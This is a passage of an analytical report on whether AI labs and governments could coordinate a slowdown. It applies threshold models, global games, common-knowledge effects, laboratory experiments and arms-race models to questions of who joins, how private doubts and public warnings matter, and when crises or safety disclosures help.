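In the AI industry, this theory seems to fit individuals best. An employee who wants a slowdown may keep quiet if colleagues appear not to want one, and a large public petition can correct that impression. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave this kind of reason for signing *Pacing the Frontier*, saying that it "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Common knowledge is what everyone knows and knows that everyone else knows. The theory fits whole labs less well. Kuran's citizens ignore their own effect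 on the outcome because each is one among millions, but a leading lab can't reasonably ignore its effect. A lab may also keep racing because it values the business more than the safety, and then it has no hidden preference to reveal.

### A tipping point in the laboratory

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, produced tipping points under controlled conditions. They recruited 194 people online and randomly assigned them to ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, they paired up group members and showed each pair a picture of a face. Both people proposed a name for it at the same time, earning money if the names matched and losing money if they didn't. Participants saw only the choices made in their own pairs, but every group quickly settled on one name. The researchers then added confederates who kept proposing a different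 name.

Each of the five trials compared two groups of the same size, one in which confederates made up less than 25 percent and one with more confederates. The smaller minorities, which made up at most 21 percent of their groups, all failed. By the last round, an average of only 6 percent of the ordinary participants in those groups were using the new name. Minorities of 25 to 27 percent won over between 72 and 100 percent of the others, and one of 31 percent won over everybody. In one trial, the two groups differed by a single confederate, and only the larger minority succeeded.

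A player who knew that only a quarter of the group used the new name would have done better to keep using the old one. But players had to judge from recent encounters, about a dozen in the model that best fitted their behaviour. By chance, some met the new name often enough to switch, which made others more likely to meet it too. The predicted tipping point rises with the length of players' memories but stays well below half the group.

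Centola and colleagues do not expect the 25 percent threshold to hold everywhere, and a slowdown probably needs a higher one. Players in their experiment earned the same whichever name everyone used, so an even chance of meeting the new name was enough to make switching worthwhile. In this report's first example of slowing or racing, slowing is worthwhile only if there is at least a two-thirds chance that the other party will slow too. The confederates also kept using the new name throughout, while a lab that slows alone may run out of money or change its mind. Every member of a group could meet every other, so no pair could wait for each other in isolation. The threshold is also hard to apply to six labs, because a quarter of six is one and a half.

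### Explaining a cascade and predicting one

Threshold models are much better at explaining cascades than at predicting them. After an innovation has spread through a village, researchers can infer people's thresholds from the order in which they adopted it. Granovetter admits that this is tautological, since thresholds inferred from an outcome are bound to fit it. *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us* (2012) argues that popular accounts of the Arab Spring left out important parts of his model.

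A real test of a threshold model has to estimate thresholds in one place and use them to predict behaviour in another. Granovetter describes an attempt by David Dozier, who studied when women in 23 Korean villages first adopted family planning between 1964 and 1973. Dozier related each woman's threshold to her characteristics in 18 of the villages, then predicted the outcomes in the other five. When those characteristics explained less than half of the variation in thresholds, the predictions were worse than those of ordinary statistical methods. Once they explained slightly more than half, the predictions became far better, and many were nearly perfect. But nobody could have measured some of the characteristics beforehand. For AI, there is no comparable set of earlier races from which to estimate thresholds. Granovetter also thinks thresholds are specific to a situation, so a lab's response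 to a voluntary safety accord may not show how it would respond to a pause.

The basic model also assumes that someone who joins at one level of participation will not want to leave at a higher one. Granovetter mentions cautious rioters who would join when half the crowd had but leave at 90 percent, for fear of reprisals. A lab might also leave, because the prize for racing is largest when every rival has slowed. Suppose that the third of the six labs slows when two, three or four others have, but goes back to racing when all five have. Its exit drives out the sixth lab, which needs five others. With only four others left, the third lab slows again and the rest return, so the cycle repeats and the slowdown never becomes stable.

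The players are also short-sighted, in that each reacts to the number that have joined so far and ignores how its own entry would affect the others. In the stalled example, the second lab waits for two others to join, although its own entry would bring in all the rest within four more rounds. If it knew their thresholds, it might well join, depending on what it stood to lose before the others did.

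Outcomes are hardest to predict when there are few parties. Even in crowds of 100, the outcome can depend on who happens to be there. Granovetter imagines a city whose residents' thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 99 percent, and crowds that form at random. Of these crowds, 37 percent have no instigator, and another 14 percent have one instigator but nobody with a threshold of 1. So more than half of the crowds have at most one rioter, while in some others from the same city everyone riots.

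The same calculation for six labs, each equally likely to have any whole-number threshold from 0 to 5, gives similarly scattered results. All six slow in 36 percent of cases, none does in 33 percent, and only some do in the rest. A forecaster who knew only this distribution of thresholds could not confidently predict the outcome.

A little unpredictability in individual behaviour can make a large group easier to predict. Macy and Evtushenko let people occasionally join before reaching their threshold, or hold back after reaching it. They used Granovetter's bell curve of thresholds, with an average of 25 and a standard deviation of 12.2. Without this randomness, about a quarter of the groups of 100 reached nearly full participation and the rest failed. With it, every group reached nearly full participation, because somebody eventually joined by accident and bridged the gap between thresholds.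 The randomness helped much less in groups of ten, where the standard deviation of the final turnout was still 21 percentage points after 100 rounds, compared with 27 without it. Small groups tend to have wider gaps and have fewer people who might bridge them by accident. Macy and Evtushenko conclude that anyone organising a small group has to make sure that everyone shows up, especially the instigators.

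## How do private doubts about the danger and about rivals decide who joins?

In a threshold model, each party can see how many others have joined, but labs and governments may have to decide before they can see this. Each also has its own evidence about how dangerous AI is and about how many rivals would have to slow down for a slowdown to help. Economists study such decisions with global games, coordination games in which each player gets a slightly noisy private signal about the situation.

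In an ordinary coordination game, mutual slowing and mutual racing can both be stable, and the theory then gives no reason to expect one rather than the other. Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, trace this problem to two simplifying assumptions: that the facts are common knowledge, and that in equilibrium each player is certain what the others will do. Global games drop the first assumption, so players are no longer certain what the others will do, and often only one equilibrium is left.

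### Two investors

Carlsson and van Damme (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, showed this for games with two players and two choices. In one of their examples, two people decide whether to invest. Staying out pays nothing. Investing pays v if the other person also invests and v − 1 if not. If v is above 1, investing is the better choice whatever the other person does, and if v is below 0, staying out is better. If v is between 0 and 1, there are two equilibria, one in which both invest and one in which neither does.

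Now suppose that neither investor knows v exactly. Each has only a private estimate, equal to v plus a random error with a standard deviation of, say, 0.35. An investor whose estimate is below 0 stays out. An investor whose estimate is just above 0 thinks there is about an even chance that the other's is below 0, so the risk of investing alone is too high and this investor stays out too. The same argument rules out investing at any estimate below 0.28. Once both investors know that, the cutoff rises to 0.40, then 0.46, then 0.48, and so on towards 0.5.

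A second chain of reasoning starts from high estimates. An investor whose estimate is above 1 invests, which makes investing the better choice for anyone with an estimate above 0.72, then above 0.60, and so on down to 0.5. The two chains meet there, so each investor invests if their estimate is above 0.5 and stays out if it is below. With smaller errors, the chains take more steps but still meet at 0.5. Both investors would gain from investing together whenever v is above 0, so they usually miss a gain when v is between 0 and 0.5.

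Carlsson and van Damme proved that players in such games choose the risk-dominant equilibrium as the errors shrink toward zero. In the first slow-or-race game that equilibrium was mutual racing, so two parties with slight private doubts about the payoffs would both race.

### When enough parties would join

In 1998, Morris and Shin used the same idea to study speculators who attack a fixed exchange rate, which collapses if enough of them sell the currency. Like such an attack, a slowdown works only if enough parties take part. Nobody appears to have published a global game of an AI slowdown, so the application here is this report's own.

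Let θ be the share of parties that must join for the slowdown to work. Joining costs c, which is between 0 and 1, and brings a benefit of 1 if the slowdown works. A party that joins therefore gets 1 − c if it works and −c if it fails, while a party that stays out gets 0. Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan (2007), in *Dynamic Global Games of Regime Change*, use the same payoffs for events such as revolutions and bank runs. If θ were common knowledge, there would be three cases:

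- **θ is 0 or less:** the slowdown works however few join, so joining is right.
- **θ is above 1:** the slowdown fails even if everyone joins, so staying out is right.
- **θ is between 0 and 1:** everyone joining and nobody joining are both stable.

Suppose instead that each party's only information about θ is a private signal with a small error. A low signal favors joining, so each party joins if its signal is below some cutoff. The marginal party, whose signal is exactly at the cutoff, is indifferent between joining and staying out.

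The parties that join are those with lower signals than the marginal party's. To estimate how many will join, the marginal party has to guess its rank among all the parties, which it can't infer from its signal. As far as it knows, it is equally likely to hold any rank from most optimistic to most pessimistic, so the share that joins is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1.

The chance that this share is at least θ is then 1 − θ, and the marginal party's expected payoff from joining is:

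(1 − θ)(1 − c) + θ(−c) = 1 − θ − c

This is zero when θ = 1 − c. If the errors are very small, nearly everyone joins when θ is below this value and nearly nobody joins when it is above. The slowdown therefore works exactly when θ is at most 1 − c.

Corsetti, Dasgupta and colleagues derive the same limit from two equations in *Does One Soros Make a Difference?* (2004). Let x\* be the cutoff signal, θ\* the highest θ at which the slowdown works, σ the size of the errors, and F(z) the probability that an error is at most z times σ.

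- At θ\*, just enough parties have signals below the cutoff: F((x\* − θ\*)/σ) = θ\*
- At the cutoff, the chance of success just covers the cost: F((θ\* − x\*)/σ) = c

If errors in either direction are equally likely, the two left-hand sides add up to 1, so θ\* + c = 1 whatever the size of the errors.

When c is 0.3, the slowdown works if it needs no more than 70 percent of the parties to join. When c is 0.6, the limit is 40 percent.

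| Share that must join | Chance of success if every level of participation is equally likely | Result when c = 0.3 | Result when c = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70% | Works | Works |
| 50% | 50% | Works | Fails |
| 80% | 20% | Fails | Fails |

In each of the three failures, every party would have been better off if all had joined, by 0.7 at a cost of 0.3 and by 0.4 at a cost of 0.6. The parties stay out, even though their errors about θ may be tiny, because each needs a minimum chance of success before it joins and can't count on the others to join.

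Labs could behave this way without long chains of reasoning. Morris and Shin show that a player can estimate θ, assume that every level of participation is equally likely, and choose the best action under that assumption. The assumption is wrong for most players, since a player with a very encouraging signal should expect most others to join, but it still leads each of them to the equilibrium choice.

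Participation can change sharply near the limit. If c is 0.3 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, 85 percent of parties join when 65 percent are needed. When 75 percent are needed, only 51 percent join, and the slowdown fails.

With six labs, the marginal lab considers any number of others joining, from zero to five, equally likely. Counting itself, it puts the chance of success at (7 − m)/6 if m labs are needed. A slowdown that needs five labs can therefore work when c is 0.3, and one that needs three can work when c is 0.6. If all six are needed, c can be no higher than one-sixth, which gives a single likely holdout a great deal of power over the rest.

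### How the danger enters

The cost c is measured relative to what a working slowdown is worth to those who join it. If evidence of danger doubles that value while the cost in lost business stays the same, c falls from 0.6 to 0.3 and the limit rises from 40 to 70 percent. Doubts about rivals mostly concern θ, because the number of parties that must join depends on how much damage the others could do. A discovery that even a small lab could cause a catastrophe would raise the value of a slowdown, but also the share of parties needed for one to work.

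The benefit of 1 has to be something that a party gets only by joining. Outsiders would share much of the safety that a slowdown brought, and they could go on taking customers from the labs that had slowed. If an outsider gets b when the slowdown works, joining adds only 1 − b, and the limit falls to:

θ\* = 1 − c/(1 − b)

When c is 0.3 and b is 0.5, the limit is 40 percent instead of 70. Once b reaches 0.7, joining is never better than staying out, however many others join. Better information about rivals would not help then, but a penalty for racing or a benefit reserved for those that slow might.

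The two-thirds chance that a party needed in the first slow-or-race game corresponds to a c of two-thirds. With many such parties, a slowdown would work only if it needed no more than a third of them to join.

This analysis also assumes that joining is a strategic complement, meaning that each party has more reason to join as more others do. Morris and Shin warn that if this assumption fails near the cutoff, some patterns of error in the signals leave no equilibrium in which each party simply joins when its signal is below a certain level. The assumption might fail for a slowdown if the prize for racing kept growing as more rivals slowed.

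Labs can also choose among many speeds, not only between slowing and racing. Frankel, Morris and Pauzner proved in *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities* that as the errors vanish, a single outcome remains for any number of players and choices. But which outcome remains may depend on fine details of the errors. The simple limit of 1 − c is therefore most reliable for a yes-or-no decision among similar parties, such as whether to sign an agreement with fixed terms.

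### Would anyone stop alone?

Both chains of reasoning in the investment example depended on extreme estimates. One started from estimates so low that staying out was right whatever the other person did, and the other from estimates so high that investing was right regardless. Even when such extremes, called dominance regions, are very unlikely, they can determine what players do in ordinary cases.

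It is easy to imagine conditions in which a party should stay out of a slowdown whatever the others do. For example, a secret project that no agreement could reach might make any slowdown useless. It is harder to imagine a party slowing down even if it were sure that nobody else would. If everyone knows that no party would ever do this, then nobody joining is an equilibrium whatever signals the parties receive, so private doubts no longer rule out general racing. There may also be equilibria in which many join, and the outcome again depends on what the parties expect of one another.

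Angeletos and colleagues show how this extreme can disappear. In their model, players can attack a regime repeatedly. Once it has survived an attack, everyone knows that it isn't among the weakest regimes, which would have fallen to any attack. From then on, nobody has a reason to attack alone, and there is always an equilibrium without further attacks. Likewise, if everyone learned from one failed slowdown that a few parties were not enough, an equilibrium in which everyone races could exist from then on.

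Amodei, who leads Anthropic, writes in his second essay on pacing that he believes AI can be built safely, but that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He does not make this conditional on what rivals do. If other labs take him at his word, Anthropic could supply the missing extreme, a lab that would stop alone. The other labs need only think it possible that Anthropic's private evidence will one day be bad enough.

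The promise might not work this way, for two reasons. In that passage Amodei does not say what evidence would change his mind. He also opposes a pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first, and that concern could remain even if Anthropic lost confidence in its own methods. A lab that thought a rival was about to build something still more dangerous might then find reasons to continue.

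In the model by Roussel and colleagues, evenly matched rivals would pause together only if a catastrophe were at least 2.6 times as bad as losing, and one would pause alone only if it were at least 9.9 times as bad. These figures assume that k, which measures how much speed racing adds, is 1.5. The model's formulas imply that if k were 2, the first figure would rise only slightly, to 2.9, but the second would rise to about 18. When racing adds more speed, fewer parties would therefore stop alone, even if they remain almost as willing to stop together.

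Greater danger may not make stopping more attractive. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that each choose a speed between a pause and a full race, while the level of capability that is safe rises at a steady rate. In one pattern of play, two tied firms pause when their capabilities are not too far above the safe level and race when they are further above it, possibly because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long to be worthwhile. If labs behaved like this, very alarming evidence might not lead any of them to stop alone.

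### One very large party

The analysis so far assumes that no single party is big enough to change the outcome much, which is plainly wrong for the United States and may be wrong for China. Corsetti and colleagues add one large speculator to a crowd of small ones. In a slowdown, the large speculator could be a party with a share λ of the total, with the small parties together holding the remaining 1 − λ.

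Suppose that everyone's errors are small but the large party's are much smaller than the rest. In equilibrium, the small parties can then rely on it to join whenever its joining would make the slowdown work. The marginal small party still treats every level of participation among the other small ones as equally likely, so it puts the chance of success at (1 − θ)/(1 − λ). Setting this equal to c gives:

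θ\* = 1 − c + λc

If the large party has half of the total and c is 0.6, the limit rises from 40 to 70 percent. Much of this rise comes from the small parties, which are more willing to join when they know the large one is likely to take part. A large party with poor information helps less, since the others can't predict what it will do. If its share is no greater than c, it has no effect on the limit.

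The large party can have much more influence if it moves first and the others see its choice. The table gives the largest share that a slowdown could require and still work, assuming the large party has half of the total and the small parties' errors are tiny.

| Large party | c = 0.3 | c = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 40% |
| Poorly informed, choice unseen | 79% | 40% |
| Well informed, choice unseen | 85% | 70% |
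| Poorly informed, seen to join | 85% | 70% |
| Well informed, seen to join | 100% | 100% |
| Poorly informed, seen to stay out | 35% | 20% |
| Well informed, seen to stay out | 0% | 0% |

When the large party is far better informed, the others ignore their own signals and copy it. Its size then makes no difference, so a fairly small party could have the same effect if everyone trusted its information and noticed its decision. When the large party is poorly informed, moving first still removes the others' uncertainty about what it will do, and its size matters again. In both cases, the large party can also stop a slowdown by visibly staying out.

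Parrack estimates that the US has 90 percent of the combined American and Chinese AI compute. If influence were proportional to compute and c were 0.6, a well-informed US whose choice others did not see would raise the limit from 40 to 94 percent. A well-informed China, with the remaining 10 percent, would raise it only to 46 percent. But the US counts as one large party only if its labs act together, perhaps because a law requires them to. If each lab waits for the others, they are still separate parties with a coordination problem.

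The large party also has to want the slowdown to succeed. Corsetti and colleagues give the example of a pension fund that owns many assets in the threatened currency. The fund would rather there were no attack, and its presence makes one less likely, but it may join an attack it thinks likely to succeed. Similarly, a government that valued its lead in AI more than the added safety might accept a slowdown that was coming anyway, but make others less willing to start one.

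### Disagreement about the danger

The parties in these games may be unsure whether a slowdown will work, but agree on what it would be worth. Labs and governments also disagree about its worth, because they disagree about how dangerous AI is. Shadmehr and Bernhardt (2011), in *Collective Action with Uncertain Payoffs*, study citizens who have to judge from private information both what a successful revolution would bring and whether others will join. Under some conditions, a citizen who is too willing to revolt makes others less willing.

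An invented example with two labs shows how this can happen. The slowdown works only if both join. If they do, each lab gains 10 if the danger is real and loses 30 to needless delay if it is a false alarm. A lab that joins alone loses 2. Both labs start out thinking the danger is as likely to be real as not. Each then runs its own tests, which give the right answer 70 percent of the time.

Suppose the second lab's tests have found danger. A joint slowdown is worthwhile only if the danger is at least 75 percent likely to be real, and this lab's own evidence makes it only 70 percent likely. What it should do depends on how the first lab decides:

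- **The first lab joins only if its own tests find danger.** The slowdown then takes place only when both sets of tests agree, which makes the danger 84 percent likely to be real. The second lab gains about 1.4 on average by joining, even allowing for the risk of being alone.
- **The first lab joins whatever its tests find.** The slowdown would then rest on the second lab's evidence alone. The second lab would lose 2 on average by joining, so it stays out.

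An unconditional joiner can prevent the slowdown here, because its decision gives the others no information about the danger, whereas in Granovetter's crowd someone willing to riot alone could only help to start a riot. A lab known for its caution might therefore persuade fewer rivals than one known for its scepticism. But this depends on how much each lab would lose from a needless slowdown. If each lost 10 instead of 30, the second lab would gain more from an eager partner than from a selective one.

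Shadmehr and Bernhardt also find that less accurate information about the value of a revolution can make revolt more likely. This can happen in the same example if both labs start out 78 percent sure that the danger is real. Without tests, each expects to gain 1.2 from a joint slowdown, so both can agree to join. With tests, a lab that finds nothing becomes only 60 percent sure. If its rival joins only on finding danger, this lab stays out, because it might end up slowing down alone and would lose about 0.3 on average by joining. The labs then slow down together only when both find danger, which happens 40 percent of the time.

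The tests raise each lab's expected gain, by its own reckoning, from 1.2 to about 2.8, because the labs avoid most of the needless slowdowns. But when the danger is real, the labs now slow down together only about half the time. People who would suffer from a catastrophe but lose little from a delay might prefer the labs to have no tests.

Sharing the results would help if the labs could believe each other. Morris and Shin study a version of the investment example in which each player can announce a private estimate before choosing. They add a small payoff that each player gets if the other invests, even if the player receiving it stays out. If this payoff is zero or negative, both can tell the truth and invest whenever it is worthwhile. If it is positive, each wants to persuade the other to invest even when planning to stay out, so they won't be fully honest, although some communication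 may still help. The payoff is probably positive for competing labs, since each gains customers and time when a rival slows.

*A model of early warning systems in an AI race* describes a similar problem between two labs. Each has a private early warning system and decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. A lab that is shown evidence may suspect its rival of exaggerating the danger to slow it down. The labs also wait for a higher level of risk than they should before acting, because they fear falling behind, so even compelling warnings can fail to make them cooperate.

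## When does a public warning or declaration help?

Labs that keep their evidence to themselves can all be worried and still race, because none of them knows how worried the others are. A public warning could change this, because each lab would learn something about the danger and also know what its rivals had just learned. Knowing what rivals have learned can have the stronger effect, and it does not always favour a slowdown.

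### Knowing that the others know

Suppose every student in a class has privately heard that the instructor will be late. If someone announces it to the whole class, nobody learns anything new about the instructor, but each student now knows that the others know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* uses an example like this to show how an announcement turns a fact that everyone knows into common knowledge.

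The political scientist Michael Chwe has long argued that common knowledge, where people know something and know that others know it too, matters whenever people want to do what others do. His *Mark Zuckerberg wants people to understand common knowledge* describes a test by a researcher named Arias, who used a radio soap opera about violence against women. The programme did not significantly change the attitudes of people who listened at home on a CD player, but it had an effect when people heard it over the village loudspeaker or at community meetings. People at a meeting can also discuss the programme, so common knowledge may not explain the whole difference.

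Advertisers seem to value common knowledge too. Chwe found that advertisers pay an exceptionally high price per viewer during the Super Bowl, and that the firms willing to pay it sell products that people prefer to buy if others do. Morris and Shin, who report this result, give the Apple Macintosh and beer as examples, and contrast them with batteries, which people buy regardless of whether others do.

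If an outside evaluator privately sent the same alarming result to six labs, each might think the others had received better news. Publishing the result would remove that doubt. A signed declaration such as *Pacing the Frontier* can similarly show people that others are willing to slow down. But it also draws attention to who hasn't signed, and a lab that had hoped its rivals would follow may learn that they won't.

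### When public news decides the outcome

The global game of a slowdown can include public news. As before, θ is the share of parties that must join for the slowdown to work, joining costs c, and a working slowdown is worth 1 to those who join. Each party has a private estimate of θ, and now everyone also sees the same public estimate, z. The precision of an estimate is 1 divided by the variance of its error. Let α be the precision of the public estimate and β that of the private ones. Angeletos and Werning, in *Crises and Prices*, restate a result by Morris and Shin, that there is a single equilibrium for every value of z only if:

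α/√β ≤ √(2π), or about 2.5

The reason is easiest to see when c is one half. Let x\* again be the cutoff signal and θ\* the highest θ at which the slowdown works. Two conditions have to hold:

- The party at the cutoff thinks success and failure equally likely, so its best estimate of θ is exactly θ\*. This estimate is the average of x\* and z, weighted by their precision.
- At θ\*, just enough parties have signals below the cutoff, which means that x\* = θ\* + Φ⁻¹(θ\*)/√β. Here Φ⁻¹(θ\*) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share θ\* of the curve below it.

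Together they give:

Φ⁻¹(θ\*) = (α/√β)(θ\* − z)

Plotted against θ\*, the left side is a curve with a slope of at least √(2π), and the right side is a straight line with a slope of α/√β. The line crosses the curve once if its slope is at most √(2π), but can cross it three times if it is steeper.

Suppose the private estimates have a standard error of 10 percentage points. The ratio α/√β is then 1 if the public estimate has a standard error of 32 points, and 4 if its standard error is 16 points. The table shows the largest share that a slowdown could require and still work.

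| Public estimate of the share needed | Vague public news (ratio of 1) | Precise public news (ratio of 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 63% | Over 99% |
| 50% | 50% | 3%, 50% or 97% |
| 70% | 37% | Under 1% |

Vague news moves the limit by a moderate amount. Precise news that 50 percent of the parties must join leaves three equilibria. In one, the parties expect one another to join and almost any slowdown works, while in another they expect one another to stay out and almost none does. The third lies between these two and is a tipping point like the one in Granovetter's threshold model.

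When a precise public estimate is clearly good or bad news, it determines almost by itself whether a slowdown works. A slowdown that actually needed 60 percent would still work after a public estimate of 30 percent, while one that needed only 40 percent would fail after an estimate of 70 percent. The parties follow the public estimate even though it is less accurate than their own, because they can use it to predict what the others are likely to do. In this example, any public estimate with a standard error below about 20 percentage points is precise enough to allow more than one equilibrium.

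Making private estimates more accurate restores a single equilibrium if the public estimate stays the same. Angeletos and Werning doubt that it would stay the same, because share prices and other people's visible choices are public signals that arise from private information and become more precise as that information does. In their main model, the public signal improves so quickly that there are several equilibria whenever private errors are small. If better tests inside labs soon affected share prices or rivals' visible choices, better science alone might not determine whether a slowdown happened.

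When there are several equilibria, parties can coordinate on a public signal even if it carries no information about the danger. Economists call such signals sunspots. According to *Sunspots in Global Games*, they can matter only if the game already has more than one equilibrium without them. A summit or a deadline might coordinate a slowdown this way if the parties were already willing to join together.

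### Public and private information in an experiment

*The Theory of Global Games on Test* (Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels, 2004) compared groups that had public information with groups that had only private information. An earlier version, *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture* (2002), describes the design more fully. In each of 25 sessions in Frankfurt and Barcelona, 15 students repeatedly chose between a safe option and a risky one. The safe option paid 20 points in one half of the session and 50 in the other. The risky option paid Y points, a random number from 10 to 90, if enough students chose it, and nothing otherwise. Fewer students had to choose it when Y was higher. In most sessions, it took ten of the 15 when Y was 40 and five when Y was 60.

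Everyone saw Y in 13 sessions, while in the other 12 each student saw only a private number within 10 points of Y. Nearly all the students chose the risky option when the number they saw was above some cutoff. The table gives the average value of Y above which the risky option succeeded, for first-time participants in the most common version of the game.

| | Safe option pays 20 | Safe option pays 50 |
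|---|---|---|
| Best possible for the group | 20 | 50 |
| Predicted with private information | 42 | 66 |
| Observed with private information | 44 | 55 |
| Observed with public information | 40 | 53 |

The theory's prediction was close when the safe option paid 20, but when it paid 50 the students coordinated much better than predicted. Public information helped a little more by lowering the cutoff about 2.5 points across all versions of the game, which made success about 3 percentage points more likely.

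Groups with public information behaved consistently, even though several equilibria were possible. In 24 of their 26 half-sessions, a single value of Y separated every failure from every success. This was true of only 9 of the 24 half-sessions with private information, partly because the private numbers themselves varied. But no group had both kinds of information at once, so the experiment did not test the condition on α/√β directly.

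The order of the two halves also mattered. Groups that started with the 50-point version, in which success needed fewer people, later had cutoffs in the 20-point version about 5 points lower than groups that started with the 20-point version. Heinemann and colleagues suggest that early success may have made the students trust the group more, although they may just have kept a habit of taking the risk whenever Y was slightly above the safe payoff. If trust was the reason, labs might find it easier to reach a harder joint commitment after keeping a modest one.

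### Signals from parties with an interest

In these models, the public news has no particular source. But most news about AI comes from labs and governments that want others to react in a certain way, and the others know this.

A costly move can reveal what the party making it fears. In *Coordination and Policy Traps*, Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan study a central bank that can take costly measures to deter an attack on its currency. A strong bank doesn't need them and a very weak one would gain too little, so only a bank in a middling position uses them. Speculators who see the measures therefore learn that the outcome may depend on what they expect of one another. They can coordinate on different responses to the same measures, and the bank's best policy depends on which one they settle on. In the published version, *Signaling in a Global Game* (2006), this dependence can remain even if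 each speculator sees the policy slightly differently.

A government that wanted the AI race to continue could threaten to move its contracts away from any lab that paused. The threat would make pausing more expensive, but it would also suggest that the government thought a joint pause was possible.

Parties can also manipulate the information itself. *Information Manipulation, Coordination, and Regime Change* (Edmond, 2013) models a regime that secretly spends money to look stronger than it is. Citizens know regimes do this but can't tell a strong regime from a weaker one that is pretending. If the number of information sources is fixed, making each source precise enough helps the regime survive. More sources make the regime easier to overthrow, unless controlling many costs little more than controlling a few. This gives some reason to prefer several independent evaluators of AI systems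 to one authoritative report that a lab can influence.

Declarations can help even when there is no penalty for lying. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) models two states that would each rather not arm if the other doesn't, except for a small chance that either is an aggressive type that always arms. Fear of this type can lead a nervous state to arm, which gives a calmer one reason to arm as well, until an arms race is certain. But if the aggressive type is rare enough, there is an equilibrium in which the two states talk first and an arms race becomes very unlikely. The messages identify the moderately nervous types, so their fear no longer leads calmer types to arm.

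There is always another equilibrium in which neither state listens to public statements. The equilibrium in which statements help also depends on aggressive types being rare. Some Chinese experts in Global Times see American calls for a slowdown as containment, so they evidently don't think aggressive types are rare.

### Information about rivals

A declaration about danger may also reveal how far a lab has got. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) ask whether it is safer for rivals to know each other's progress. In their model, two states differ in research capability, and each decides how much performance to give up for safety. The state with the better remaining performance is more likely to win, and if its technology is unsafe, the disaster hits both. A parameter m, called decisiveness, measures how much a small lead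 matters. The winner is random when m is zero, and the state with the better performance always wins when m is very large.

Public information about capabilities has two opposing effects. States that learn they are far apart compete less, since the laggard can't easily catch up and the leader can afford to be careful. States that learn they are close cut corners to get ahead. With public information and a very large m, the leader's chance of causing a disaster if it wins is:

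1 − Δ/η

Here Δ is the gap in capability and η is how bad it is to lose to a rival whose technology is safe. The formula applies when Δ is smaller than η, and a leader with a larger gap takes no risk. If η is 0.9, a leader ahead by 0.45 accepts a 50 percent chance of disaster, and one ahead by 0.09 accepts a 90 percent chance.

In the main illustration, where capabilities range from 0 to 1.44, public information is safer than private information when m is below 6 and more dangerous when m is above 6. When m is 6, a performance lead of 0.1 gives a state a 65 percent chance of winning. The race is at least as safe if neither state knows even its own capability, because neither can then tell whether cutting corners would help.

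They illustrate these effects with four historical cases:

| | Small gap with the leader | Large gap with the leader |
|---|---|---|
| **Capabilities private** | South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret, without setting off a race | The United States wrongly believed it was far behind in long-range missiles, and built them rapidly |
| **Capabilities public** | The United States sped up its space programme after the Soviet launch of Sputnik | Most states gave up nuclear weapons in return for help with peaceful nuclear technology |

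The missile case only partly fits. The United States had learned by 1961 that it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union only four, but it kept building and had over 1,000 by 1965.

For AI, this is a reason not to treat all openness alike. The leading American labs are close to one another, so news of a breakthrough at one could make the others less careful. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* supports the same worry about players who learn they are behind. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when developers are confident about what it takes to succeed, as the builders of the atomic bomb were by 1942. If AI labs are similarly confident, publishing exact capabilities may be riskier than publishing evidence of danger alone. But a slowdown also requires the parties to check on one another, which is hard to do without revealing something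 about capabilities.

### Waiting for a crisis

A serious AI accident would be a public signal that no lab or government chose to send. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the British policy institute Chatham House, argues that rapid progress towards international agreement may be possible only after such an accident. The United States and China put national advantage first, companies have far more money and expertise than their regulators, and governments disagree about basic facts. A crisis could make the consequences of doing nothing too serious to ignore.

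Their precedents include the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, which led to binding conventions on nuclear safety that Cold War tensions had blocked. The financial crisis of 2007–08 led to new capital rules for banks and to the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system. The response to COVID-19 was much less coordinated. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute such differences to four things:

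- whether people see the event as a shared threat or as an isolated failure
- whether somebody has the recognised authority to act quickly
- whether institutions that can carry out the decisions already exist
- whether the main parties have enough reason to keep the reforms going

When Chernobyl created an opening for agreement, governments could already negotiate through the International Atomic Energy Agency. Such openings don't last, because attention moves on and the old interests regain influence. Wilkinson and colleagues therefore recommend drafting treaties in advance with agreed red lines, giving AI safety institutes formal crisis powers, and setting up back-channels between governments.

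The examples show that crises can help parties reach agreement, but not that a crisis is necessary. In Tan's model, a limited disaster would not deter rivals that were each sure the other would go ahead. In a coordination game, a crisis could raise the value of a slowdown and let every party see that the others had noticed the crisis too. But it would not settle what they should do next, and a precise public signal can support fears that others will go ahead as well as hopes that they will slow down. A treaty drafted in advance would give the parties something definite to expect of one another.

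### When a warning reveals progress

A frightening demonstration of AI also shows rivals what capabilities they could have. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. It restricted access to the model and began helping defenders patch their systems. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called the presentation "fear-based marketing". *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) uses this case to introduce a model of the problem.

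In the model, a lab with verified evidence of a hazard decides whether to publish it. Publishing helps defenders reduce the risk, but a rival may infer that the lab is ahead and speed up its own research. Labs with a valuable lead have the most to lose from this, so they stay silent more often. A sensible rival therefore treats a voluntary warning as weaker evidence of progress than the same finding from a compulsory test. If the rival always sped up after a warning, few advanced labs would issue one, and a warning would often be too weak a sign of progress to make speeding up worthwhile. Over a wide range of cases, the rival therefore speeds up only some of the time.

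Ding's main reply to the objection is that a voluntary warning can reduce the risk even if it sometimes speeds up a rival. If a lab gains nothing from a warning except a smaller chance of an accident that would hurt it too, it will issue one only when it expects the defenders to lower the risk by more than the rival raises it. This is no longer guaranteed if the lab also gains publicity or a subsidy. Altman's complaint was in effect that Anthropic had gained publicity.

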